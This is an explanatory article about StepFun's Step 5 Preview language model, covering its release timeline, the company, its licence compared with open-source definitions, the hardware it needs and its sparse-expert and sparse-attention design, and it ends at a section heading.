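# StepFun's Step 5 Preview: its weights, design, benchmark score and price

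## What StepFun released, and when

Step 5 Preview is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots and coding assistants. StepFun, a company in Shanghai, released it on 20 September 2026. The model accepts text and images and returns text. StepFun built it mainly for long jobs, such as programming and financial research, that take many steps without a person guiding each one. Customers could use it only as an online service until 15 October, when the company put the model itself online for anyone to download. StepFun released the finished version, Step 5, on 1 December.

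### What the model takes in and gives back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. It computes which token should come next in a text, appends it, and repeats this on the longer text until the answer is complete. The numbers that determine this computation are the model's weights, or parameters. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well.

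According to StepFun's launch announcement, *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), the model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 27 billion of them for any one token. The download page, StepFun's *Step-5-Preview*, lists a more precise total of 604 billion. The model is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, while the number used per token roughly determines how much arithmetic the computer does for each token.

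凤凰网科技's *阶跃发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (2026) reported that StepFun opened its API (application programming interface) to all customers on launch day, with the weights to follow. With an API, the customer's program sends a request to a company's servers, which run the model and return the answer, and the company charges by the token. Anyone who has the weights can instead run the model on their own machines and modify it.

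Step 5 Preview can handle up to one million tokens in a single request, a limit known as its context window. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, puts this at about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial in its launch listing, *Step 5 Preview*. Output is limited to 64,000 tokens, or a little under 100 pages at the same rate, according to the *Step 5 Preview* entry on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many different models. Customers who want a longer piece of work have to request it in parts.

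StepFun had agentic tasks in mind, which a model carries out over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or files, deciding on each step after seeing the result of the last. *阶跃杀回第一梯队，Agent开始算总账* (市象, 2026), a commentary on the launch, describes a small example in which the model searched the 2026 half-year reports of China's listed liquor makers for stories worth pursuing. The model settled on 19 companies and read about 41 official documents and 30 supporting articles. When a PDF required a login, it looked for another source, and it left missing figures blank for a person to check. After seven minutes it had produced nine files, including a log of anomalies and a list of interview questions. 市象 admired the care taken but gave no count of errors, so the example shows what such work involves better than it shows how well the model does it.

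### The company

StepFun was founded in April 2023, according to its profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its founder and chief executive, Jiang Daxin, was previously a global vice president at Microsoft. In January 2026 Yin Qi, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Megvii, became chairman, in charge of strategy and technical direction. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) lists the rest of the core team as Zhang Xiangyu, chief scientist, and Zhu Yibo, chief technology officer, and reports that people in the industry count StepFun among China's "six little tigers" of large models.

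StepFun is well funded. In December 2024 it raised several hundred million dollars from investors including Tencent, Qiming Venture Partners and a Shanghai state investment company. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026, again with Tencent among the backers, and nearly $2.5 billion in May. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) puts the two 2026 rounds together at more than 20 billion yuan. The same report gives revenue of nearly 500 million yuan for 2025, less than a fortieth of what the two rounds raised, and a forecast of about 1.2 billion for 2026.

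The May investors include Huaqin and Longcheer, which assemble phones and other devices for other brands; OmniVision, which makes image sensors; and ZTE, which sells phones. This suggests that they expect StepFun's customers to come from the device industry. StepFun describes its strategy as "AI plus devices", and 市象 reports that StepFun's models are on more than 42 million phones, from brands including OPPO and Honor, and in Geely cars. In July 2026 StepFun launched its own phone, the STEPX Neo, according to 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞*.

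StepFun also hoped to sell shares in Hong Kong. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was about to file for a listing, and that major investors valued it at up to $12 billion. 联合早报's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) carried reports on 4 December that StepFun had suspended the listing after the downfall of Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. The city's state funds had backed the company.

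### From Step3 to Step 5

StepFun at first advertised the size of its models. Its Hugging Face profile, which predates the current models, highlights Step-2, a "trillion-parameter" language model, and two models for images, Step-1V and Step-1.5V. The models after Step-2 were much smaller.

Step3, from 2025, had 321 billion parameters in total and 38 billion active. StepFun described it as "designed end-to-end to minimize decoding costs", where decoding is the stage at which a model writes its answer token by token. Step 3.5 Flash went further in the same direction, with 196 billion parameters in total and about 11 billion active. NVIDIA's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) dates it to February 2026, and a post that TestingCatalog (2026) reproduced puts the release on or just before 2 February. Step 3.7 Flash followed on 28 May. It was a modest update. NVIDIA's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes it as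 the text model of Step 3.5 Flash with image input added, which presumably accounts for the extra two billion parameters.

| Date | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Step3 | 321 billion | 38 billion | about 65,000 |
| February 2026 | Step 3.5 Flash | 196 billion | 11 billion | about 256,000 |
| 28 May 2026 | Step 3.7 Flash | 198 billion | 11 billion | about 256,000 |
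| 20 September 2026 | Step 5 Preview, through the API | 600 billion | 27 billion | 1 million |
| 15 October 2026 | Step 5 Preview, weights | 600 billion | 27 billion | 1 million |
| 1 December 2026 | Step 5, through the API | about 600 billion | about 27 billion | 1 million |

(There is no Step 4 among the model families on StepFun's download page. The numbering goes straight from 3.7 to 5.)

Step 5 Preview has nearly twice as many parameters as Step3 but uses fewer of them for each token, 27 billion against 38 billion. The share of parameters used for each token fell from about 12% in Step3 to under 6% in the Flash models and 4.5% in Step 5 Preview. Step 5 Preview is larger than the Flash models on both measures, with three times the total parameters and about two and a half times the active ones. StepFun had spent the first half of 2026 on small, fast models and was now applying what it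 had learned to a large one.

StepFun released the weights 25 days after launch, on the day it had promised. 每日经济新闻's *阶跃Step 5 Preview权重开放* (2026), citing the company's official account, reported that StepFun had posted them on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site, with a technical blog post and open-source development tools. The weights come in two number formats, BF16 and FP8, which use 16 bits and 8 bits per weight, so the files are roughly 1.2 terabytes and 0.6 terabytes. Anyone can download them, but neither version fits in an ordinary computer's working memory. In practice, the release lets companies other than StepFun offer the model as a service and lets researchers with access to a cluster study its internals.

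Step 5 arrived 72 days after the Preview. 爱范儿's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026) describes the same underlying architecture with further tuning for software engineering, tool use and professional workflows, and less of the needlessly long reasoning that had bothered developers. Faisal's *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model That Cuts AI Task Costs* (2026) reported on 2 December that Step 5's weights were still to come. For now, people can download only the Preview, although StepFun recommends Step 5.

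### What StepFun said the model was for

The launch announcement names four uses: AI coding, software engineering, professional knowledge work and finance. StepFun distinguishes the first two only loosely. Its examples of development work include fixing bugs, adding features, restructuring code and setting up the environment a program runs in. All four uses involve long inputs, repeated use of tools and a finished deliverable. Finance got special attention because StepFun thinks it tests everything at once. An analyst has to know how to read accounts and value a company, how a change in one industry spreads to others, and what to do when two sources define the same figure differently.

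The announcement's main theme, however, is efficiency. Its full title refers to a new "Pareto frontier" of intelligence and efficiency. A model is on the Pareto frontier of score and cost if no other model is at least as good on both and better on one. StepFun claimed to offer a combination of score and cost that buyers could not get before, with a cost per task one eighth that of Claude Opus 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

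StepFun says it leads with this because agents change what a buyer needs. When a model answers single questions, a buyer can simply choose the one with the best answers, since the bill is small either way. When a model works for hours, the bill grows quickly, because at every step the model usually has to process the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the record after 100 steps is 500,000 tokens long, which fits comfortably in the context window, but the model has by then processed about 25 million tokens of input in total. Providers discount text they have already processed, which lowers the bill considerably. StepFun argues that a model for everyday work should therefore balance ability against cost, efficiency and range of use, and that the next stage of progress will come from more efficient computing as well as more of it.

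市象 adds a supply-side version of the argument, saying that token use has grown several hundredfold or even a thousandfold while computing power has grown less than threefold. It attributes these figures only to "public data" and gives no dates, so they are hard to rely on, though few people in the industry would dispute that token use has grown faster than computing power.

A less flattering explanation is that StepFun emphasizes ability per dollar because it cannot claim first place on ability. Its announcement highlights three benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare models) on which Step 5 Preview did especially well, but on each of them it came behind Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is probably part of the reason, but I would be surprised if it were most of it, because StepFun was already designing for low running costs with Step3 in 2025, more than half a year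 before this launch.

### The launch listing

Artificial Analysis listed Step 5 Preview as a "Proprietary model" with a score of 44 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. It ranked the model 25th of 200 and recorded prices of $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens.

Each of these entries depends on a definition or a date. "Proprietary" means that the weights are not available, which was true until 15 October. The score of 44 is from version 4.3 of the index, and a later page, Artificial Analysis' *StepFun*, lists the same model at 29. The 200 models are those that Artificial Analysis puts in the same class as Step 5 Preview, out of more than 650 on its charts. The prices are per million tokens, so the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

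## Proprietary, open weights, open source: which the model was

On launch day, Artificial Analysis called Step 5 Preview proprietary and StepFun called it open source. Artificial Analysis was right, because nobody outside StepFun could download the model yet. On 15 October it became available to download as an open-weights model, not an open-source one, with restrictions on some commercial uses.

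### Three terms at two dates

Artificial Analysis calls a model proprietary until its weights are available, however cheap its API and however much the developer has published about it. After that the model is open weights, and a second label describes the licence. "Commercial Use Restricted" means that commercial use is subject to conditions, and "Non-commercial" means that the licence forbids it. (Artificial Analysis also uses the proprietary label to decide which models to rank a model against.)

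"Open source" is a stricter term. It comes from software, where the usual reference is the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, has maintained since 1998. It says a licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the program for any purpose, including business, without a fee or further agreement. In 2024 the Initiative added a definition for AI systems, which requires developers to share the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

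| Term | Test | 20 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nobody outside the developer can download the weights | Yes | No |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the weights | No | Yes |
| Open source | Anyone can also use, change and share the model for any purpose without a further agreement | No | No |

In its launch announcement, StepFun wrote in a single sentence that Step 5 Preview was "still an open-source model" and that the weights would follow on 15 October, so its use of the present tense was more loose than deceptive. But StepFun also used the label to rank the model among the top three open-source models in the world on the Intelligence Index. A ranking of open models is useful mainly to people who want to run one themselves, and on 20 September they could not run this one.

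Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, looked at what StepFun had put online by then. The Hugging Face page for the BF16 weights held only a small configuration file, with no weights, licence or description of the model. Cornelißen concluded that without a licence text one could say nothing, even provisionally, about running the model oneself. Cornelißen was right not to assume a licence. StepFun had released earlier models under a standard open-source licence, and a reader could reasonably have expected the same again, but the company chose different terms this time.

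The same article covers two other Chinese models released that week, which were open to different degrees. China Telecom published the weights of Xing4.0, a small language model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image 2.1, an image generator, for non-commercial use only, although its four predecessors had all been under Apache 2.0. On 20 September, people could use Step 5 Preview commercially through its API but could not download its weights.

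When the weights came out on 15 October, the Chinese news outlets 智东西 and 金融界 called the model open source in their headlines, *OpenRouter周榜全球第二，这个国产模型终于开源了* (2026) and *国产大模型Step 5 Preview开源，阶跃星辰正式开放其权重* (2026). Two others described the release more accurately. 每日经济新闻 wrote that StepFun had opened the weights, and 爱范儿 wrote that anyone in the world could download them free of charge.

### The licence

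StepFun released the weights under a licence of its own, the StepFun Model License 1.0. 박정환 (2026), in *StepFun, Step 5 Preview 가중치 공개*, a guide for Korean developers, summarizes the main terms:

- Most users need no contract with StepFun.
- A business that sells access to models it hosts needs a separate commercial contract if its annual revenue is above $20 million.
- A maker of hardware devices needs a commercial contract too.
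- Neither kind of company needs one if it uses the model only in-house.
- A model trained to a substantial extent on Step 5 Preview's outputs counts as a derivative of Step 5 Preview.

(The Korean sentence could also mean that the $20 million threshold applies to device makers as well. Any well-known phone brand is far above it, so the difference matters mostly to hardware startups.)

Under these terms, a hospital could run the model on its own servers and adapt it to its own records without asking permission. A hosting startup with $5 million in revenue could sell access to it, but a large cloud company would have to negotiate first. A phone maker could let its engineers write code with the model, but would need a contract before using it to run the assistant on its phones. NVIDIA, whose revenue is many thousands of times the threshold, offers developers a free online version of Step 5 Preview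 (NVIDIA, 2026), so it presumably has an agreement with StepFun.

The last term on the list concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of another. It probably matters to device makers, because no phone can hold a model of 600 billion parameters. A phone maker that wanted to run a model on the device would have to train a much smaller one, and Step 5 Preview's answers would be convenient training material. If the small model counts as a derivative, the phone maker presumably needs a contract for that as well. StepFun would find this hard to enforce, since answers are ordinary text and a finished model contains no record of its training data. A large company with a legal department might comply anyway.

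The licence fails the Open Source Definition on several points. The definition forbids discrimination against groups of people or fields of endeavour, and gives business use as an example of something a licence may not restrict. Hosting models and making devices are both business uses. The definition also requires that everyone who receives the program get the rights without having to sign an additional licence, but the two groups have to sign one. It also protects the right to sell the program as one component of a larger product, such as a phone with a built-in model.

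The treatment of derivatives is less clearly a problem, because some well-established open-source licences also require modified versions to stay under the original terms. But these licences normally don't cover a program's output. For example, the licence of an open-source word processor wouldn't normally apply to a novel written in it, or even to the code of a competing word processor written in it.

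The newer definition for AI systems would also exclude Step 5 Preview. 爱范儿's list of what came with the weights includes neither training code nor training data. Very few large models would meet this definition, so failing it doesn't set StepFun apart. Even StepFun's earlier, more freely licensed models had such gaps. The European Open Source AI Index's *NextStep* entry, on an image generator that StepFun released in August 2025, records an Apache 2.0 licence and downloadable weights, but notes that StepFun described the data sources only in the abstract.

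StepFun usually released its models under Apache 2.0 until Step 5 Preview. It put the code and weights of Step3 under that licence in 2025, and NVIDIA lists the same licence for Step 3.7 Flash, released in May 2026. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, modify and sell the work, whatever their revenue, provided they pass on the licence and copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. A phone maker can therefore still build a product on Step 3.7 Flash without a contract, but not on Step 5 Preview, the stronger model that followed less than five months later.

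StepFun may have changed its terms because its business had changed. *China's StepFun beats Apple and OpenAI to 'world's first AI phone'* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company introduced its own phone in July, between the two releases. Other phone makers, already StepFun's customers, were now also its competitors. An Apache licence would have let them use StepFun's best model in their own assistants for free. The rule for hosting businesses is easier to explain, since StepFun sells access to the model and would rather not compete with a large cloud company selling it for less.

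Other Chinese developers were doing this too. AGI-Signal's *免费的代价* (2026), published ten days before the launch, found that Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were all turning their open-source licences into a way of charging as they expanded abroad.

The restrictions affect only a small number of companies, and researchers and small companies can largely ignore them and use the model for free. But the affected companies include the ones best placed to offer the model to everyone else. Most people who use an open-weights model never download it, and instead buy access from whichever host is cheapest or most reliable. Under Apache 2.0, any host can enter that market, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Under StepFun's licence, large hosts need StepFun's consent, which gives it some influence over the price even on machines it does not own.

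### What it takes to run the weights

Permission to run the model is of little use without the hardware. StepFun uploaded the weights at three levels of precision. The BF16 version uses two bytes per weight, so its 604 billion weights take up about 1.21 terabytes, which matches the size 박정환 reports.

The FP8 version's files total about 650 gigabytes, more than the 604 expected at one byte per weight, because only the expert sub-networks in most of the model's layers are stored in 8-bit form. The rest, including the attention mechanism (which relates each token to earlier ones) and the part that processes images, stays at 16 bits. Engineers commonly make this compromise because the experts take up most of the space and are usually less affected by rounding.

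The third version, NVFP4, uses a 4-bit format from NVIDIA and takes up about 394 gigabytes. StepFun's download page lists it at 321 billion parameters, but it almost certainly has the model's full 604 billion or so. Two 4-bit weights fit in one byte, and Hugging Face appears to count each pair as a single parameter. That would mean about 566 billion weights are in 4-bit form, counted as 283 billion, and 38 billion are still at 16 bits. The file size supports this. NVFP4 needs an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate 566 billion weights take 318 gigabytes, and the other 38 billion take 76, for a total of 394.

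Graphics processors (GPUs) do the computing, and the weights have to fit in their memory. The table uses the set-ups that 박정환 lists from the model's instructions. The H200 and B300 are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs with 141 and 288 gigabytes of memory, respectively.

| Version | Size of weights | Example set-up | Total GPU memory | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,210 GB | 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | about 1,050 GB |
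| BF16 | 1,210 GB | 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | about 1,090 GB |
| FP8 | 650 GB | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | about 480 GB |
| FP8 | 650 GB | 4 B300 | 1,152 GB | about 500 GB |
| NVFP4 | 394 GB | 4 B300 | 1,152 GB | about 760 GB |

The BF16 version is slightly too large to fit on the eight H200s that one server normally holds, so it needs two servers. For that reason, most people who run the model themselves will probably choose FP8.

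The memory left after the weights are loaded has to hold the attention cache, the intermediate results that the model stores for every token so far and uses to compute the next one. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests the server handles at once. With FP8 on eight H200s, about 480 gigabytes remain for the cache and the software's own needs. A single request of one million tokens would fit only if each token took up less than 480 kilobytes, and ten simultaneous requests of 100,000 tokens each would need about the same amount of memory. An operator who runs out has to accept shorter texts or fewer users. StepFun describes the BF16 set-ups as a starting point for loading the weights and does not promise enough memory for a full-length request.

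The 4-bit version, NVFP4, leaves the most memory free, yet its instructions cap the context at 320,000 tokens, about a third of what the model can handle. The cap is puzzling because the memory the weights take up cannot explain it. NVFP4 also runs only on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B300 but not the older H200.

On release day, NVIDIA announced that the 4-bit version could process almost 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU. The accompanying chart shows that handling more users' requests together increases a GPU's total output but makes each user wait longer for the next token. Output increases because the GPU can load a set of weights from memory once and apply it to all the requests.

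| Speed for each user | Throughput per GPU |
|---|---|
| about 14 tokens per second | about 7,800 tokens per second |
| about 100 tokens per second | about 3,700 tokens per second |
| fastest setting on the chart | about 830 tokens per second |

NVIDIA's headline figure comes from the first row, where a 1,000-token answer takes over a minute. At 100 tokens per second, the same answer takes ten seconds, but the operator needs about twice as many GPUs for the same total throughput.

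NVIDIA measured this on a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, using requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, plus another 32,000 tokens of text shared by all requests. Few operators have such a rack, and requests in long agentic tasks often grow much longer. If the throughput figure includes both input and output, as is common in charts of this kind, eight of every nine tokens counted are input. The chart includes no other models, so it cannot show whether Step 5 Preview is unusually fast. It does suggest that large hosts, the ones that need StepFun's permission, can serve the model to many people at once.

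Developers needed a special package from StepFun to run the model with vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs that load a model's weights and answer requests. 爱范儿 reported on release day that the model could run on both programs, but as of 23 October, according to 박정환, their regular releases still did not support it. Such gaps usually close within weeks.

金融界 reported that Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, announced support for Step 5 Preview on its MTT S5000 card on the day of the release, so buyers are not entirely tied to NVIDIA. The report does not give a speed, so it is hard to say how practical the card is for running the model. The support could still matter a good deal to Chinese companies, since American export controls restrict their access to NVIDIA's best chips.

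### Safety tests, and why StepFun cannot take the weights back

Neither StepFun nor any outside tester appears to have published safety tests of Step 5 Preview. Such tests typically measure how readily a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, and how it behaves when unsupervised. The latter is clearly relevant to a model built for long agentic tasks.

The timing of safety tests matters more for open weights than for an API. Until 15 October, StepFun could have responded to a serious problem by blocking certain requests, suspending an abusive customer, retraining the model or switching it off, and the change would have reached every user at once. But StepFun cannot see what people do with the weights on their own machines, and a corrected version reaches them only if they choose to install it.

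StepFun could delete its pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope, but this would only stop new downloads from those pages. An early count on Hugging Face showed 287 downloads across the three versions. Some of these may have been partial or repeated, but anyone with a complete copy can duplicate it and pass it on. StepFun could also sue people who break the licence, if it can find them, which might deter a cloud company but would be unlikely to deter a criminal.

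People who hold the weights can also alter the model's behaviour. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can remove these refusals from an open-weights model. Doing this to Step 5 Preview would take a lot of computing power, since training a model normally needs more memory than running it. But people can rent servers by the hour, so the cost would mainly deter casual misuse.

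None of this shows that Step 5 Preview is dangerous. Stronger models were already available through APIs, and 박정환 reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Step 5 Preview only fourth among open-weights models in late October. The release may therefore have added little to what a malicious user could already do. Tests would have helped to settle that, and would have been most useful before 15 October, when StepFun could still have acted on the results.

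The same permanence is an advantage for legitimate users. A company that relies on the API has to accept any change StepFun makes to the price or the model, and it would have to find a replacement if StepFun withdrew the Preview in favour of Step 5, whose weights were still unpublished in early December. A company with its own copy of the Preview can keep using it unchanged for as long as it has the hardware. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

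## How the model works: sparse experts, 92 layers and selective attention

StepFun's technical blog post *Inside Step 5 Preview* describes the design, and 智东西 went through the post on the evening the weights came out. Much of it concerns reading. An agent reads tool results, documents and the record of its own work, and usually writes much less than it reads. StepFun wanted a model that could draw conclusions from up to a million tokens of this material at a tolerable cost.

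Like nearly all large language models, Step 5 Preview is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to compute the probability of each possible next token.

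### Sparse experts

In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward part of a layer is one large network. In a mixture of experts, many smaller networks, the experts, take its place. StepFun's earlier model Step3 makes a convenient example, because StepFun lists its dimensions in full. Five of its 61 layers are ordinary ones and the other 56 have 48 experts each. In those 56 layers, the following happens to each token:

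1. A small network called the router computes a score for each of the 48 experts from the token's vector.
2. The router picks the three experts with the highest scores.
3. The three experts process the vector, and the layer combines their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
4. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token regardless of the scores, and the layer adds its result to the others.

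There are 17,296 ways to choose three experts from 48, and the router makes a new choice for each token in each layer. The shared expert can learn whatever nearly all tokens need, so the others don't each have to learn it again. (The word "expert" suggests a specialist in law or chemistry, but nobody assigns subjects. The router and the experts develop their division of labour during training, and it is often hard to describe in human terms.)

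StepFun has since moved to more experts and a more selective router. According to NVIDIA, Step 3.7 Flash has 288 experts and uses 8 for each token. That is 2.8% of them, compared with 6.3% in Step3. Both models use a larger share of their parameters than of their experts, because attention and other shared parts run for every token. Step 5 Preview uses only 4.5% of its parameters, so its router presumably selects less than 4.5% of its experts.

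A model does roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and token. Step 5 Preview therefore does about 54 billion operations per token, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention. A model of the same size without experts would do 1.2 trillion. A mixture of experts usually does much better than an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters, because it has more room to store what it learned, but this doesn't make Step 5 Preview as good as a 600-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token.

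The design reduces arithmetic more than memory traffic. Different tokens need different experts, so a server that handles many requests at once uses most of them. If each token used the same share of experts as in Step 3.7 Flash, chosen at random, 64 tokens would together use about 84% of the experts in a layer, and the GPU would have to read all of those from memory.

### Why 92 layers

Step 5 Preview has 92 layers. Step3 had 61 and Step 3.5 Flash had 45, according to ApX, a site that collects model specifications. 市象 called 92 a fairly aggressive depth for a model of this class. 智东西 reports that the open models Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 are about as deep, but Step 5 Preview has less than a quarter of their total parameters and less than a third of their active ones.

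StepFun calls the design "narrow and deep" because it used the model's parameters for more layers rather than wider ones. A model's width is the length of the vector it passes from layer to layer. A layer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width, so a model half as wide can have about four times as many layers for the same total.

Its reason is that an agent may have to connect several facts in sequence, and a model with too few layers can run out of layers before it has connected them all. Suppose an agent is checking a factory's suppliers. It reads in one file that the factory buys a part from company A, in another that A belongs to company B, and in a third, opened an hour later, that B has lost its export licence. To see the problem while reading the third file, the model has to connect B to A and then A to the factory. The second step depends on the result of the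 first, so it has to happen in a later layer.

A model can get around this by reasoning in writing. Once it has written "A belongs to B", that conclusion is part of the text, and the model can use it from the first layer onward when producing each later token. But written reasoning is slow and expensive because the model produces it one token at a time, whereas it can read many tokens at once. StepFun argues that when an agent receives a lot of new text after every tool call, it is often impractical for it to reason through all of that text in writing. The agent then has to rely on "implicit reasoning", which happens inside the model's layers as it reads.

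Other developers have tried to get the same benefit by passing the vector through the same layers several times, which adds steps without adding parameters. StepFun took the more direct approach and added layers.

A fixed number of layers does limit how many dependent steps a model can take for one token, but it is less clear that this limit matters in practice at 60 layers and stops mattering at 92. Few business documents require a chain of dozens of steps, though a model may need several layers for what a person would count as one step. Only a quarter of the 92 layers can access distant text directly, as the next part explains, so the model has 23 layers for connecting a chain of facts scattered across a long file.

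智东西 reports no experiment on depth. A good experiment would be to train two models with the same data, computing power and number of parameters, one deep and narrow and the other shallow and wide, and test both on questions that require connecting distant facts without written reasoning. StepFun's stronger claim is that depth makes the model comparable at long tasks to models with trillions of parameters. Benchmark scores can show whether it is comparable, but not whether depth is the cause, because these models also differ in data and training.

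Depth also has drawbacks. Each layer uses the output of the one before, so a GPU cannot compute all 92 at once for the same token, and a deeper model tends to take longer to produce each token. Deeper models are also harder to train.

### Attention and the long context

For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. All three are vectors. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and turns the results into weights:

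weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The product q·kᵢ is large when the query and the key match well. The weights add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. When the model reads "its licence", for example, a well-trained layer might give most of the weight to the name of the company that "its" refers to.

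The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The tenth token takes ten comparisons and the millionth takes a million, so reading n tokens takes about n²/2. That is 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as many. An ordinary transformer makes this many comparisons in every layer.

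Step 5 Preview avoids most of this work by restricting attention in 69 of its 92 layers. These layers use sliding-window attention, in which a token can draw only on a fixed number of the tokens just before it. In the other 23, a token can draw on the whole text. The two kinds alternate in a ratio of three to one, so one of the 23 layers can bring in information from a distant page and the next few can combine it with the local context. StepFun describes the sliding-window layers as gated, which usually means that each layer multiplies its attention output by learned factors between zero and one, so it can add almost nothing when the window contains nothing useful.

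StepFun used the same three-to-one mix in an earlier model, Step 3.5 Flash, according to that model's technical report. The earlier model's window was 512 tokens, according to ApX.

For the layers that need less computation, StepFun also considered several forms of linear attention. A linear attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of the individual keys and values, so the computation per token doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Raschka explains in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that Moonshot AI's Kimi models use one such method, KDA, alongside full attention. StepFun found little difference in performance between the options and chose the sliding window because it was the simplest and worked better with speculative decoding.

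In speculative decoding, a quick drafting component guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. This saves time when the guesses are right. When one is wrong, the model has to discard it and everything after it. A sliding-window layer can delete the rejected tokens' keys and values, but a linear attention layer has mixed them into its summary, so it has to restore a saved copy of the earlier summary or recompute it.

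With a window of 512 tokens, the 69 sliding-window layers would make about 35,000 comparisons for each new token, however long the text. At a million tokens, the other 23 layers would make 23 million if they compared the new token with every earlier one. Those 23 layers would then make nearly all the comparisons, and StepFun's main innovation over the Flash design is aimed at them.

### Sparse GQA

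StepFun calls its method Sparse GQA. GQA, or grouped-query attention, is a common way to save memory. An attention layer normally has many heads, each of which does the calculation above separately and can pick up a different kind of connection. In GQA, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the model stores fewer of them. Step 3.5 Flash has 64 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, according to ApX, so it stores an eighth of what it would if each head had its own set. Fireworks AI's *Kernel Optimization for MiniMax M3 on NVIDIA Blackwell* gives 64 heads and 4 sets for M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

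The sparse part is a search that comes before the main calculation. For each token, one of the 23 layers does roughly the following:

1. It represents the earlier text as blocks of 8 consecutive tokens. Each token has an index key, an additional key for searching that all the groups of heads share, and the layer compresses the 8 index keys in a block into one.
2. It scores every block for relevance to the current token.
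3. Each group of heads selects the highest-scoring blocks for itself, up to a total of 4,096 tokens, or 512 blocks.
4. The layer computes ordinary attention over the original keys and values of the selected tokens, and over the tokens so far in the current, unfinished block.

Alibaba's Qwen models use a similar method, which shows one way the compression and scoring can work. Raschka's *Qwen Sparse Attention* describes how the layer averages the keys of four neighbouring tokens to get one key for the block. Several small search heads compare their queries with this key, and the layer sets any negative results to zero and adds up the results to get the block's score. It then selects 512 blocks, or 2,048 tokens.

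The compression affects only which blocks the layer selects. Once the layer selects a block, it reads all 8 tokens in their original form, so a figure in a table isn't averaged with its neighbours. But if one important token sits among seven irrelevant ones, the block may score too low to be selected, and the layer then misses that token completely.

The share of the text that each group reads falls as the text gets longer:

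| Length of text (tokens) | Blocks | Share selected |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 512 | 100% |
| 32,000 | 4,000 | 12.8% |
| 128,000 | 16,000 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 0.4% |

Up to 4,096 tokens, the layer uses every token, so the search saves no computation. At a million tokens, the main calculation covers about one token in 244, but the layer still has to score all 125,000 blocks to find the right ones. The computation for each new token therefore keeps growing with the length of the text, but much more slowly than with full attention, because there is only one score for every 8 tokens and each score usually takes less computation.

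Sparse attention doesn't free the memory used by unselected tokens, because the model may select them for the next token. If the 23 layers have the same head dimensions as those of Step 3.5 Flash, they store about 94 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 94 gigabytes for a million tokens. That would fit easily in the 480 gigabytes that the FP8 version leaves free on eight H200s, though the search keys and software also need room.

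### How much the search misses

StepFun reports that its configuration has 78.06% coverage, compared with 79.09% for a finer-grained reference method. 智东西 doesn't define coverage, but in work on sparse attention it usually means the share of full attention's total weight that falls on the selected tokens. If full attention would give three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search selects the first two, coverage is 80%.

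On this definition, the tokens that Step 5 Preview selects would have received about 78% of the weight, and the model ignores the other tokens. This probably does less harm than it seems, because in a long text much of the weight is typically spread over very many tokens that each contribute little. A model that trains with sparse attention can also learn to concentrate its weight on fewer tokens.

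The reference method, which presumably selects tokens one at a time or in smaller blocks, misses about 21% itself. Using blocks of 8 therefore lowers coverage by only about one percentage point, which supports StepFun's choice of block size. The comparison doesn't show how much the model loses by ignoring most of the text. Measuring that would require comparing the answers of models with sparse and full attention on the same long documents. A model with 78% coverage on average could also miss the passage that matters most to a user, such as a footnote that changes a company's valuation.

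### Comparison with DeepSeek's method

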